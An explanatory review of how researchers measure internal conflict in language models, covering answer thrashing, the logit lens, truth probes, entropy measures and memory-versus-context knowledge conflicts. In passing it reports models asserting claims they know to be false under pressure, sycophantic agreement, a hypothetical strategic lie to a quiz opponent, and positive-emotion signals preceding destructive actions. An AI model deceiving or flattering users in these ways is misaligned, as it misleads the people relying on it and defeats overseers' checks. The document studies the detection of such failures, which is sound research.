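# Can a Language Model's Lack of Internal Conflict Signal Danger?

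## What internal conflict in a language model is, and why its absence might matter

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate, and partway through that computation, two candidates that cannot both be right may each have support. Internal conflict is activity inside a model that supports two or more incompatible answers or actions during one computation. Researchers who find it usually treat it as a warning sign. But a model may also sometimes go wrong with less conflict than it should have, and the missing conflict could then be a clue.

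### Answer thrashing

Detecting internal conflict normally requires instruments, but in one rare behaviour it shows in the model's text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning during training swung back and forth between two answers. In its example, a geometry problem, the model gets to −½S = −12, works out that S = 24, and writes that the area is 48. It remarks on the error, works out 24 again, writes 48 again, and the text becomes steadily more agitated ("OK I think a demon has possessed me"). The last lines give the correct algebra, ending in 24, followed directly by a boxed final answer of 48.

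Anthropic attributed the model's answer of 48 to an error in the answer key, which listed 48 instead of 24. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, so training had rewarded the wrong number. Evidence from inside the model supported this account. An attribution graph, which maps the internal signals that contributed to an output, traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" signal that was already active during the problem statement, before any algebra. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal state in words. From a token in the problem statement, it produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". The memorised answer was therefore active before the model calculated the correct one, and it later replaced the correct one in the output. Replacing a computed answer with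 another in this way is called an override.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview broadened the explanation. It reports thrashing in more varied places, including on variable names in code, and concludes that memorised sequences in general can cause it, with wrongly marked answers being only one source. It puts the frequency at about 0.01% of training transcripts, some 70% lower than during the training of Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

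They also tracked emotion vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract by comparing the model's state on stories about characters feeling different emotions. On average across 40 examples of thrashing, activity on the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to its usual level on recovery. The vectors for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. Such signals are not a reliable measure of conflict, however. In Opus 4.6, a panic-and-anxiety signal that accompanied thrashing was also active on many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress, and Anthropic estimated that it appeared in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, far more than thrashing could account for.

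Anthropic did not expect to see much of this outside training, but it later turned up in deployed models for an unrelated reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes early prototypes of a safeguard that altered the model's capabilities while it was running. The prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, along with apparent distress that the researchers compared to thrashing. The version that Anthropic launched did not raise distress. A memorised answer may therefore be only one of several things that can make a model's output differ from what it has computed.

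An override can also happen with far fewer signs of conflict. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases where reasoning models under adversarial pressure reached the right option in their written reasoning but then gave the wrong letter. The researchers measured the model's probabilities after the reasoning and just before the letter. In 84% of these cases the correct letter was still the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. The failures clustered in rounds where the user had supplied a specific wrong letter.

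As models have become steadier, it matters more what observers conclude when a model shows no wavering. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts responses in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it ten or more times. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of any model measured, which may be good news, since such responses are three to five times more likely to express distress. But the same document describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with instructions to assert low-harm claims that it knows to be false. The two findings come from different tests and nothing connects them causally, but they make it hard to treat a calm transcript as proof of honesty.

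The term "internal conflict" can also mislead, because different measures of it can disagree. Anthropic's automated audits include a score for "internal conflict", meaning evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat higher on it than Claude Opus 5. Another model assigns this score by reading conversations, so it measures conflict that shows in behaviour. A model can score low on one measure and high on another, so "low-conflict processing" is meaningful only as processing that scores low on a stated measure.

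### How a model computes, and how researchers look inside

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small Google model used for the experiments in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

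The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, one vector can carry support for two conflicting answers at once, and later layers can strengthen either. Attention heads, small units that work in parallel within a layer, copy information from earlier positions to later ones but never the reverse. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

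The logit lens applies that final step early, to the vector from a middle layer, to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant wrote a prompt that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and left "pilot" for the model to complete. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer gave "co", presumably the start of "copilot". *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) gives a longer example. It uses the lens on layer 58 to transcribe a model's work on a question about the capital of the state in which President Roosevelt was born. The transcript includes both New York City and Albany, then a double-check, and ends with Albany.

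Such pictures can mislead in two ways. First, the lens may show a word that plays no part in the answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state or country containing a given city, and found the state or country readable both at the city's name and at the position where the answer appears. Swapping it at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model didn't use it at the answer position. Second, the lens may miss information that is present. In tests with antonyms and translations, replacing the whole vector at a word with the vector for another word changed the answer to match in 80–88% of cases, so the vector did contain the information. Yet a refined version of the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position in an early layer. The second failure is worse for anyone looking for low conflict, since a rival answer may be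 present even when the lens doesn't show it.

Researchers have other tools, which fail in different ways:

- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (its internal numbers) to detect some property. Given activations from many true and many false statements, it learns a boundary between them and can then sort new ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it.
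- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock. Ideally each direction, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as frustration or risky code. People supply the names after looking at the text that activates a feature, so the name is an interpretation.
- **Steering.** Here the researcher changes the computation and watches the behaviour. If h is a residual-stream vector, v a direction and α a strength, steering replaces h with h + αv. If the answer changes, and a random push of the same size leaves it alone, the direction has some causal role.

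Zahedi and colleagues ran a related causal test using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the "Texas" component of the vector at "Dallas" in layer 21 with a "California" component. This changed the model's answer from Austin, at 92% probability, to Sacramento, at 89%.

Most studies measure detectors built from these tools with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, ten lies and ten honest answers make a hundred pairs of one lie and one honest answer, and if the lie gets the higher score in 80 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Values below 0.5 are also informative. If a conflict score has an AUROC of 0.2 for lies, then lies tend to show *less* conflict than honest answers, and reversing the score gives a detector with an AUROC of 0.8.

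### Four ways to end up with Sydney

Different kinds of failure can lead a language model to make the same false statement, so the statement alone does not show which one occurred. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that falsely claims a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model might lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It might have the contrary evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

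In all four failures below, the model makes a false statement. The failures differ in whether the model represents the truth and in what causes the false statement.

| Failure | Does the model represent the truth? | What makes it say the falsehood? | The Sydney version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Perhaps | A wrong answer wins with high certainty | Asked for the capital, the model gives Sydney at 95% |
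| Sycophancy | Yes, in that it rejects the claim when asked plainly | The user has asserted it | A user calls Sydney the capital and the model agrees |
| Deception | Yes | Misleading the listener serves some end | The model tells a quiz opponent "Sydney" to make them lose |
| Held falsehood | No true rival is left active | Training has made it the model's own answer | After training on many documents that call Sydney the capital, the model gives Sydney in every setting |

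The rows overlap because a held falsehood often looks like a confident error from outside. It differs only in its history and in the absence of an active "Canberra" representation. A model can make a confident error even if it would have answered "Canberra" to a differently worded question.

"Deception" is also narrower in this scheme than for Shi and colleagues, who apply the word to any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. They would also count the first two rows, as "behavioral" deception. The third row corresponds to what they call strategic deception, which requires evidence that the model has an objective, represents that misleading the listener would advance it, and selects its output for that reason. The narrow sense is more useful for studying conflict because it picks out models that represent a truth the lie can conflict with.

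The second question is the difficult one in practice. Researchers can test behaviour by asking the model plainly, many times, without pressure or misleading context, and treating an answer it gives reliably as the one it knows. They can also look inside the model for registration, a signal that two pieces of information disagree or that a claim is false. The two tests can give different results. Shi and colleagues point to work suggesting that models may encode the correct answer in their middle layers even while the output is false. They predict that researchers should also find, in a strategic deceiver, a representation of what the listener believes and of what there is to gain by misleading them.

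Sycophancy shows why registration needs its own term. When a model agrees that Sydney is Australia's capital, the error may have registered but been outweighed by the model's tendency to agree, which would be an override, or it may not have registered at all. The reply would be the same in both cases, but a good measure of conflict would distinguish them.

### Two rival hunches

Low conflict may mean that the model knows the answer. When a competent model is asked for Australia's capital, Canberra should become the leading answer across its layers with little competition. Consistent with this, Zahedi and colleagues prompted their model to reason step by step and found that the correct answer was often the top word in the residual stream before the model had written any reasoning. This held for 89–92% of questions that needed only retrieval and 39–63% of those that needed several steps. But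 they kept only questions that the model answers correctly, so the result cannot show what an early wrong answer would look like.

The other hunch is that an absence of conflict means a check failed to activate when it should have. If a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney and the model knows it is Canberra, some trace of disagreement should appear inside the model, so it would be odd for the model to agree without one. In thrashing, signs of conflict are present throughout. There are hints that conflict can also be missing where we would expect it, since Anthropic found that representations of positive emotion rose before destructive actions in an early version of Mythos Preview.

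The model's confidence curve won't show which of the hunches is right. In a survey of earlier work, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) notes that correct and incorrect predictions follow similar confidence curves across layers. If that holds for questions about capitals, the curve of a misinformed model that answers Sydney will look much like that of a well-informed model that answers Canberra. Telling them apart takes outside information, starting with what the same model answers when nobody is pressuring it.

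## How internal conflict is measured

Researchers look for conflict indirectly, in four places: the probabilities a model gives its possible outputs, the answers its intermediate layers favour, the gap between a truth probe's result and the model's stated answer, and hesitation in the written reasoning.

### Spread of the output

The standard measure of spread is entropy. If p(v) is the probability of token v at one position, the entropy there is

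H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. Computing it takes the model's output probabilities but no access to its internals.

An answer several tokens long has an entropy at each position, and combining them can hide a conflict. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried the mean over the whole output, the mean over the first 20 tokens and the single highest value. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is" with complete certainty and then splits evenly between Sydney and Canberra. The last word has an entropy of 1 bit, but the mean over all six words is only 0.17 bits. The highest value would catch this split, but it would also pick up an even split between opening with "The" and opening with "Australia's",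 which is not a conflict.

A simpler measure is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, p₁ − p₂. It measures competition between two tokens better than entropy does. If a model gives one token 70% and spreads the rest over hundreds of others, the entropy is considerable, but the gap is wide because no other token is nearly as probable.

Entropy and the gap both treat different wordings as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoids this by working with meanings. The researchers sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as one answer. The formula is the same as before, but over clusters:

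SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers in cluster c, rescaled so that P(c) sums to 1 across clusters. If the probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace P(c). For example, seven answers of "Sydney" and three of "Canberra" give an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Clustering can also detect a conflict that isn't there. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service launched, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as conflicting answers.

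A more basic limitation of semantic entropy is that it compares several runs, whereas internal conflict occurs within a single run. A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero, however much conflict occurred within each run. Farquhar and colleagues built the measure to detect wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Token probabilities might catch a few of those cases. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample while assigning its own words a low probability.

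Uncertainty is also harder to measure in reasoning models, because they write at length before answering, and that text may settle the answer before they state it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) therefore treats the probability at the answer token as only a partial measure of these models' uncertainty, most of which is spread across the reasoning.

### Disagreement between layers

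To compare layers, researchers can use the logit lens. If hₗ is the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ, the lens computes

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step, U is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This requires the model's weights and activations, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

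One option is to compute the entropy of pₗ at each layer, as *TriLens* (2026) does. But high entropy in an early layer may only mean that the model is still at an early stage of processing the question. Comparing the probabilities of the leading answers measures conflict more directly. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) notes that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word, so researchers may restrict the comparison to the possible answers and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1.

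Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, count how many layers agree with the model's final answer. For a model with L layers,

internal consistency = (earlier layers whose leading answer matches the final one) ÷ (L − 1)

and one minus this figure is a measure of layer disagreement. It gives no weight to the order of events, so other researchers count how often the lead changes hands. In models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, *What do your logits know?* (2026) counts flips between "yes" and "no" from each layer to the next, and reports more of them when the images are noisier. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, use prediction depth, the layer at which the final answer takes the lead and keeps it. Prediction depth shows when a contest ended but not whether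 there was much of one.

An invented example shows what these measures add. Two models with ten layers each answer "Sydney" with probability 0.97 and give the remaining 0.03 to "Canberra". Their output entropy is the same:

−(0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 × log₂ 0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits

In Model A, however, Canberra leads from layer 3 to layer 8. In Model B, Sydney leads throughout.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
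|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Gap between top two answers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Earlier layers that disagree with the final answer | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Changes of leading answer | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction depth | Layer 9 | Layer 1 |

The layer measures distinguish these models immediately, but no measure of the output can. Sampling ten answers wouldn't help, because each model has a 74% chance of answering "Sydney" all ten times, which would give a semantic entropy of zero.

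The meaning of the difference is less certain. Model A looks like a case of override, in which the true answer led for most of the computation but lost near the end. To confirm that, a researcher would have to steer a middle layer towards "Canberra" and see whether the output changed. Model B may have no competing true answer, or it may have one that the lens cannot show.

### A probe that disagrees with the answer

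A truth probe can sometimes find such a rival. In its usual form it takes the activations a from one layer and computes

q = σ(w · a + b)

where researchers learn the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the examples were true and false statements, q estimates the probability that a new statement is true. When a model asserts that Sydney is the capital and q is 0.05, the mismatch between probe and statement is 1 − q, or 0.95. If q is 0.90, the mismatch is only 0.10.

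Some methods get the probe's weights with less computation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) averages the activations for questions that the model ends up answering "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction predicts the model's own answer, which may not be the true one, before the model has written any reasoning. A mismatch between the model's statement and a truth probe suggests that the model represents the statement as false, whereas a mismatch with an answer probe suggests that the model has changed its answer.

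A probe trained on labelled examples detects whatever separated the two groups in those examples, which may not be the property it is named after. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' final hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct. It performed worse on question sets not used in training. So a low mismatch may only mean that the probe was not trained on the kind of lie being tested.

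The design of the probe also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, but a probe that pooled information from all the tokens so far could often recover the answer. A researcher who used only the single-token probes would have reported that the model was undecided.

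### Low readings that come from the instrument

The logit lens can also miss information, because it shows only what is already in a form the output step can use. For example, Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B how many times a given kind of item appeared in a passage. Probes on the activations at the words being counted recovered the number with an R² of up to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Yet when Garcia restricted the model's next token to the digits 1 to 9, it chose the right one 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

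The lens didn't show the count because the directions that encoded it were almost exactly at right angles to the digits' rows in the matrix U. A token's score is the dot product of the residual-stream vector with that token's row, so a direction at right angles to the row adds nothing to the score. At the last layer, the correct digit typically ranked around 55,000th in a vocabulary of about 152,000. A researcher who used the lens to check whether a true count was competing with the model's wrong answer would have seen no sign of it. When Garcia retrained part of the attention mechanism, the correct digit's median rank rose to first.

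Researchers can test for this blind spot. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the lens's accuracy when a small trained network corrects the vector first, minus the plain lens's accuracy. A large gap at a layer means that the layer contains information the plain lens misses, so a low conflict reading there is weak evidence that conflict is absent. Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer and is more reliable than the plain lens.

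A layer's bias towards one answer causes a different error. Xie and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% on one logic task, whatever the question. Such a layer's prediction matches the final answer whenever that answer is "True", which makes conflict look lower than it is, and differs whenever the answer is "False". To keep this bias out of the internal consistency score, the researchers balanced each layer's predictions across the possible answers.

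### Hesitation on the page

Written hesitation is the easiest measure to collect because it requires only the text. Researchers can count phrases from a fixed list, as *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) does with "Wait", "Hmm", "On second thought", "That's not right" and others, taking care that "waiting" doesn't count as "wait". Or they can ask another model to mark the places where the reasoning turns back. Long texts contain more of everything, so the useful figure is a rate:

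hesitation rate = number of hesitations ÷ number of reasoning steps

Boppana and colleagues tested how well a model's written reasoning tracks its internal computation. They compared three ways of finding the eventual answer at points throughout the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B: using their probe, telling the model to answer immediately, and having a separate model read the text so far. On questions that mostly needed recall, the first two methods identified the final answer long before the separate model could. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave the final choice more than 90% confidence from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

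On harder, graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and the probe improved at almost the same rate. Some of the hesitation on the easier questions was genuine too. Responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, against 0.045 in the other responses. A high rate is therefore some evidence of uncertainty in a response as a whole, but little evidence of uncertainty at any particular moment, since the researchers found no consistent link in time between a written change of mind and a shift in the probe.

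Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern without using a probe to define when the answer was settled. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. Typically, a single sentence took the model from low confidence to its final answer, and on average that sentence came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached this point within the first quarter, and gpt-oss-20b around or after the halfway mark. The later text still contained hedging and rechecking, but these had little effect on the answer. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's later text, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the text up to the turning point. They had excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning,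 so easy questions cannot explain the result.

A model might also hesitate when it is considering only one answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three models with 32 billion parameters each. About 87% of the models' reasoning texts contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per text on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one.

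The backtracking words had an internal cause. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal and extracted a direction that separated high ratings from low ones. Steering the models along this direction towards low confidence raised the probability of a backtracking word by 0.36 to 0.42, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34. So the hesitation seems to reflect doubt about whether the proposed answer is right. Such doubt doesn't require a second answer, and without one it is not internal conflict in the sense used here.

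Deliberation can result from a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the direction used for this prediction made the written deliberation longer and reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the reasoning often supported the new choice rather than opposing it.

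### Several measures on the same cases

Goel and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using five variants of small open models. They wrote 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and, in some versions, replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one. They tested which measures could distinguish the corrupted versions from the clean ones.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on the residual stream | AUROC above 0.98 for every model |
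| Best measure of output spread for each model | AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69 |
| Hedging in the text | None from the four standard models; 1–2% of responses with extended reasoning |

Someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of conflict in these computations, but the probe detected the bad number almost every time. It also worked on kinds of error left out of its training, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, so it wasn't just recognising a few familiar mistakes.

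Detecting a bad number is evidence that the model registered it, but the study gives little reason to think that this signal competed with the answer. The same probe was at chance, between 0.47 and 0.53, in predicting whether the bad number would spoil the final result. When the models redid the corrupted step, the probe fired in only 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but the models were no more accurate. They solved fewer than a third of even the uncorrupted problems, so stronger models might make better use of the signal.

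Measures within one family can also disagree. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compares them on mathematics problems that models had answered correctly. Semantic entropy correlated with problem difficulty at 0.44, and mean token entropy at only 0.14. Solution length, which isn't a measure of conflict, had a stronger correlation than either, at 0.54. The amount of conflict to expect from an honest, competent model on a hard problem therefore depends on the measure used.

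The result also depends on the point at which a reading counts as low. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers from models that reliably answered the same question correctly when it was asked plainly. It scored each answer by the probability of its first token, by the gap between the top two tokens and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it set the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers classed as certain plus the number of right answers classed as uncertain. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain, and the share varied with the measure and the model. In one setting, about a fifth of the errors from a base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those from the version trained to follow instructions reached 0.9. A threshold set on the base model would label far more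 of the instruction-trained model's errors as certain.

Anyone who claims that a model has low conflict must therefore state the measure they used, along with the layer and threshold if the result depends on them. We can say that Model B showed no disagreement between layers under the logit lens.

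## What happens when memory and context disagree

A direct way to produce internal conflict is to give a model information that contradicts what it already knows. Researchers call a disagreement between two sources of information a knowledge conflict. "Memory" here means the facts that training has stored in the model's weights, and "context" means everything in the prompt, including documents, search results and a user's own claims. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, set out three kinds:

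- **Memory against context.** A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital reads a document that says it is Sydney.
- **One passage against another.** The prompt contains two documents, and they name different capitals.
- **Memory against itself.** The training data contained both claims, and the model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

A knowledge conflict between a model's memory and its context can occur without an internal conflict, because the model's computation may give the losing answer no support.

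### Memory against context, layer by layer

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of this disagreement inside Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. They worked in four steps:

1. They asked each question without any document, to find out what the model would answer from memory.
2. They wrote two prompts for each question, one with a passage that supported the remembered answer and one with a passage that contradicted it.
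3. They recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its answer.
4. For each layer, they trained a probe to tell which kind of passage the prompt contained, and tested it on questions that it had not seen in training.

In the early layers, the probes did no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose from around layer 8, peaked at about 90% near layer 14, then fell slightly towards the output. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in Llama2-7B on three datasets. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) repeated the Llama3-8B experiment in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* and got about 80% accuracy at layer 13.

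Zhao and colleagues then tested at which layer the model's choice of source becomes predictable. Using only the prompts with contradicting passages, they trained new probes to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. These probes kept improving until layer 16 or 17, a few layers after the conflict signal had peaked. That order is consistent with the model registering a contradiction before settling it, but it does not prove that registering the contradiction influences the choice.

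There is better evidence that the choice itself can be changed in these layers. A companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), identified some sparse autoencoder features that were more active when a model followed the passage and others when it relied on memory. Subtracting one set and adding the other in layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B pushed its answers towards the chosen source. Across the models tested, the method worked about 10% better than earlier ways of steering the choice.

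### Why the activations become more skewed

Zhao and colleagues also found that in layers 20 to 30 of Llama3-8B, the residual stream was more skewed when the model followed the passage than when it answered from memory. In a skewed vector, a few of the numbers are large and most are close to zero.

The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a length of 2, but the second concentrates all of it in one number. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 for the first vector and 0.75 for the second. The researchers measured concentration with this index and two similar ones, kurtosis and the Hoyer measure. The overall size of the vectors did not differ significantly, so the model was not simply producing stronger activations when it followed the passage.

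Every prompt in this comparison contained a passage that contradicted the model's memory, so skewness indicates which source the model followed, and a concentrated vector is not a sign of low conflict. Copying a name from a passage may use fewer directions than recalling one from memory, but the study did not test this.

### Does the probe detect only odd-looking passages?

The main dataset, NQSwap, creates a contradicting passage by replacing one name with another and leaving the surrounding text alone. For example, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in a passage about the capital of France could place Rome on the Seine. A probe could learn to recognise such awkward text without detecting any disagreement with the model's memory. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, saying that datasets built by swapping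 names produce shallow contradictions between words.

The similar results on other datasets are only a partial answer, because the researchers trained new probes for each dataset, and each probe could have learned that dataset's quirks. A probe that works on data unlike its training data is more convincing. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained conflict probes on data made for knowledge editing (changing individual facts in a model) and reports that the probes still worked well on the kind of text a search system retrieves.

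Laraspata and colleagues had less success when they applied their conflict probes to Llama3-8B as it read questions paired with answers from other models, many of them false. A probe that detected any contradiction between prompt and memory should have reacted to the false answers. Instead, AUROC stayed close to 0.5, which is no better than chance, and accuracy fell in layers 15 to 25, where the probes were good at detecting conflicts with passages. The result shows that the probes are not general detectors of false claims. It does not show that they detect only odd text, because the researchers assumed without checking that the model knew the right answers, and because a short answer looks very different from a passage.

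A fairer test would use passages that are equally natural whether they are true or false. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce them, in which a language model writes a document supporting a given answer without being told whether the answer is correct. Researchers could also show the same passage to two copies of a model, only one of which had learned the relevant fact. If a probe reacted equally in both copies, it would be detecting something about the passage. Until a probe passes tests like these, a low score on an unfamiliar kind of prompt is weak evidence that there is no conflict.

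### Attention heads that change roles

Early work suggested that different attention heads supplied the competing answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick identified "memory heads", which push the model towards its memorised answer, and "in-context heads", which push it towards the answer in the prompt. Turning down a single memory head switched more than 80% of predictions to the prompt's answer.

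Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, also described the order of events, based mainly on GPT-2 XL. Early layers enrich the representations of the words in the prompt. Information about the question then moves to the last position, and in the later layers memory heads bring in the answer from memory while context heads bring in the one from the prompt. On this account, the conflict arises where their contributions merge. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

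An attention head's role can depend on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared prompts containing a single false sentence about a capital city with prompts containing a coherent paragraph supporting the false claim. They tested the four heads whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer when the prompt contained the single sentence. For two of the four, removal had the opposite effect when the prompt contained the paragraph. Removing one of these two heads raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. They conclude that influential heads can support both memory and the prompt at once, and that the balance depends on what the heads receive from earlier layers.

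Changes to several heads can also work against each other. With the coherent paragraphs, intervening on the best head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Even heads that reliably favour true answers may do so for reasons other than truth. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) found that such heads suppress copying in general, and that strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. The same head can therefore favour different sources on different prompts, so a measure of conflict that compared a fixed set of memory heads with a fixed set of context heads would be unreliable.

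### What decides which source wins

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments on 31 models. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The researchers also tested what each model could recall when the prompt contained no false statement. When a prompt named the wrong author for a book, small models almost never gave the right one. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the authors without the false statement either, so they had no memory for the prompt to contradict, and their answers don't show a preference for context.

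When models did know the facts, several things affected whether they relied on memory or context. One was post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason at length.

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models used memory more often, with a correlation of 0.53 across all models and topics |
| How common the country's name is | Models used memory more for common names in 17 of 31 cases, but not in Qwen3-32B |
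| Post-training | Memory use fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and rose by 20.9 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
| A coherent passage instead of one false sentence | All 31 models used the context more |
| Unrelated text between the false sentence and the question | Context use rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell by 38.8 percentage points in one Ministral-3 model |
| Wording of the question | Memory use in Qwen3-14B ranged from 0% to 95% |

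The prompt's wording had the most striking effect. With the same false statement in both cases, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. A researcher who tests only one wording could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a general property of the model.

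### Passages that contradict each other

When a prompt contains both a true and a false statement, a model's memory may influence which one it follows without supplying the answer directly. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence that agreed with its memory and another that contradicted it. The model chose the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it appeared to copy that answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it.

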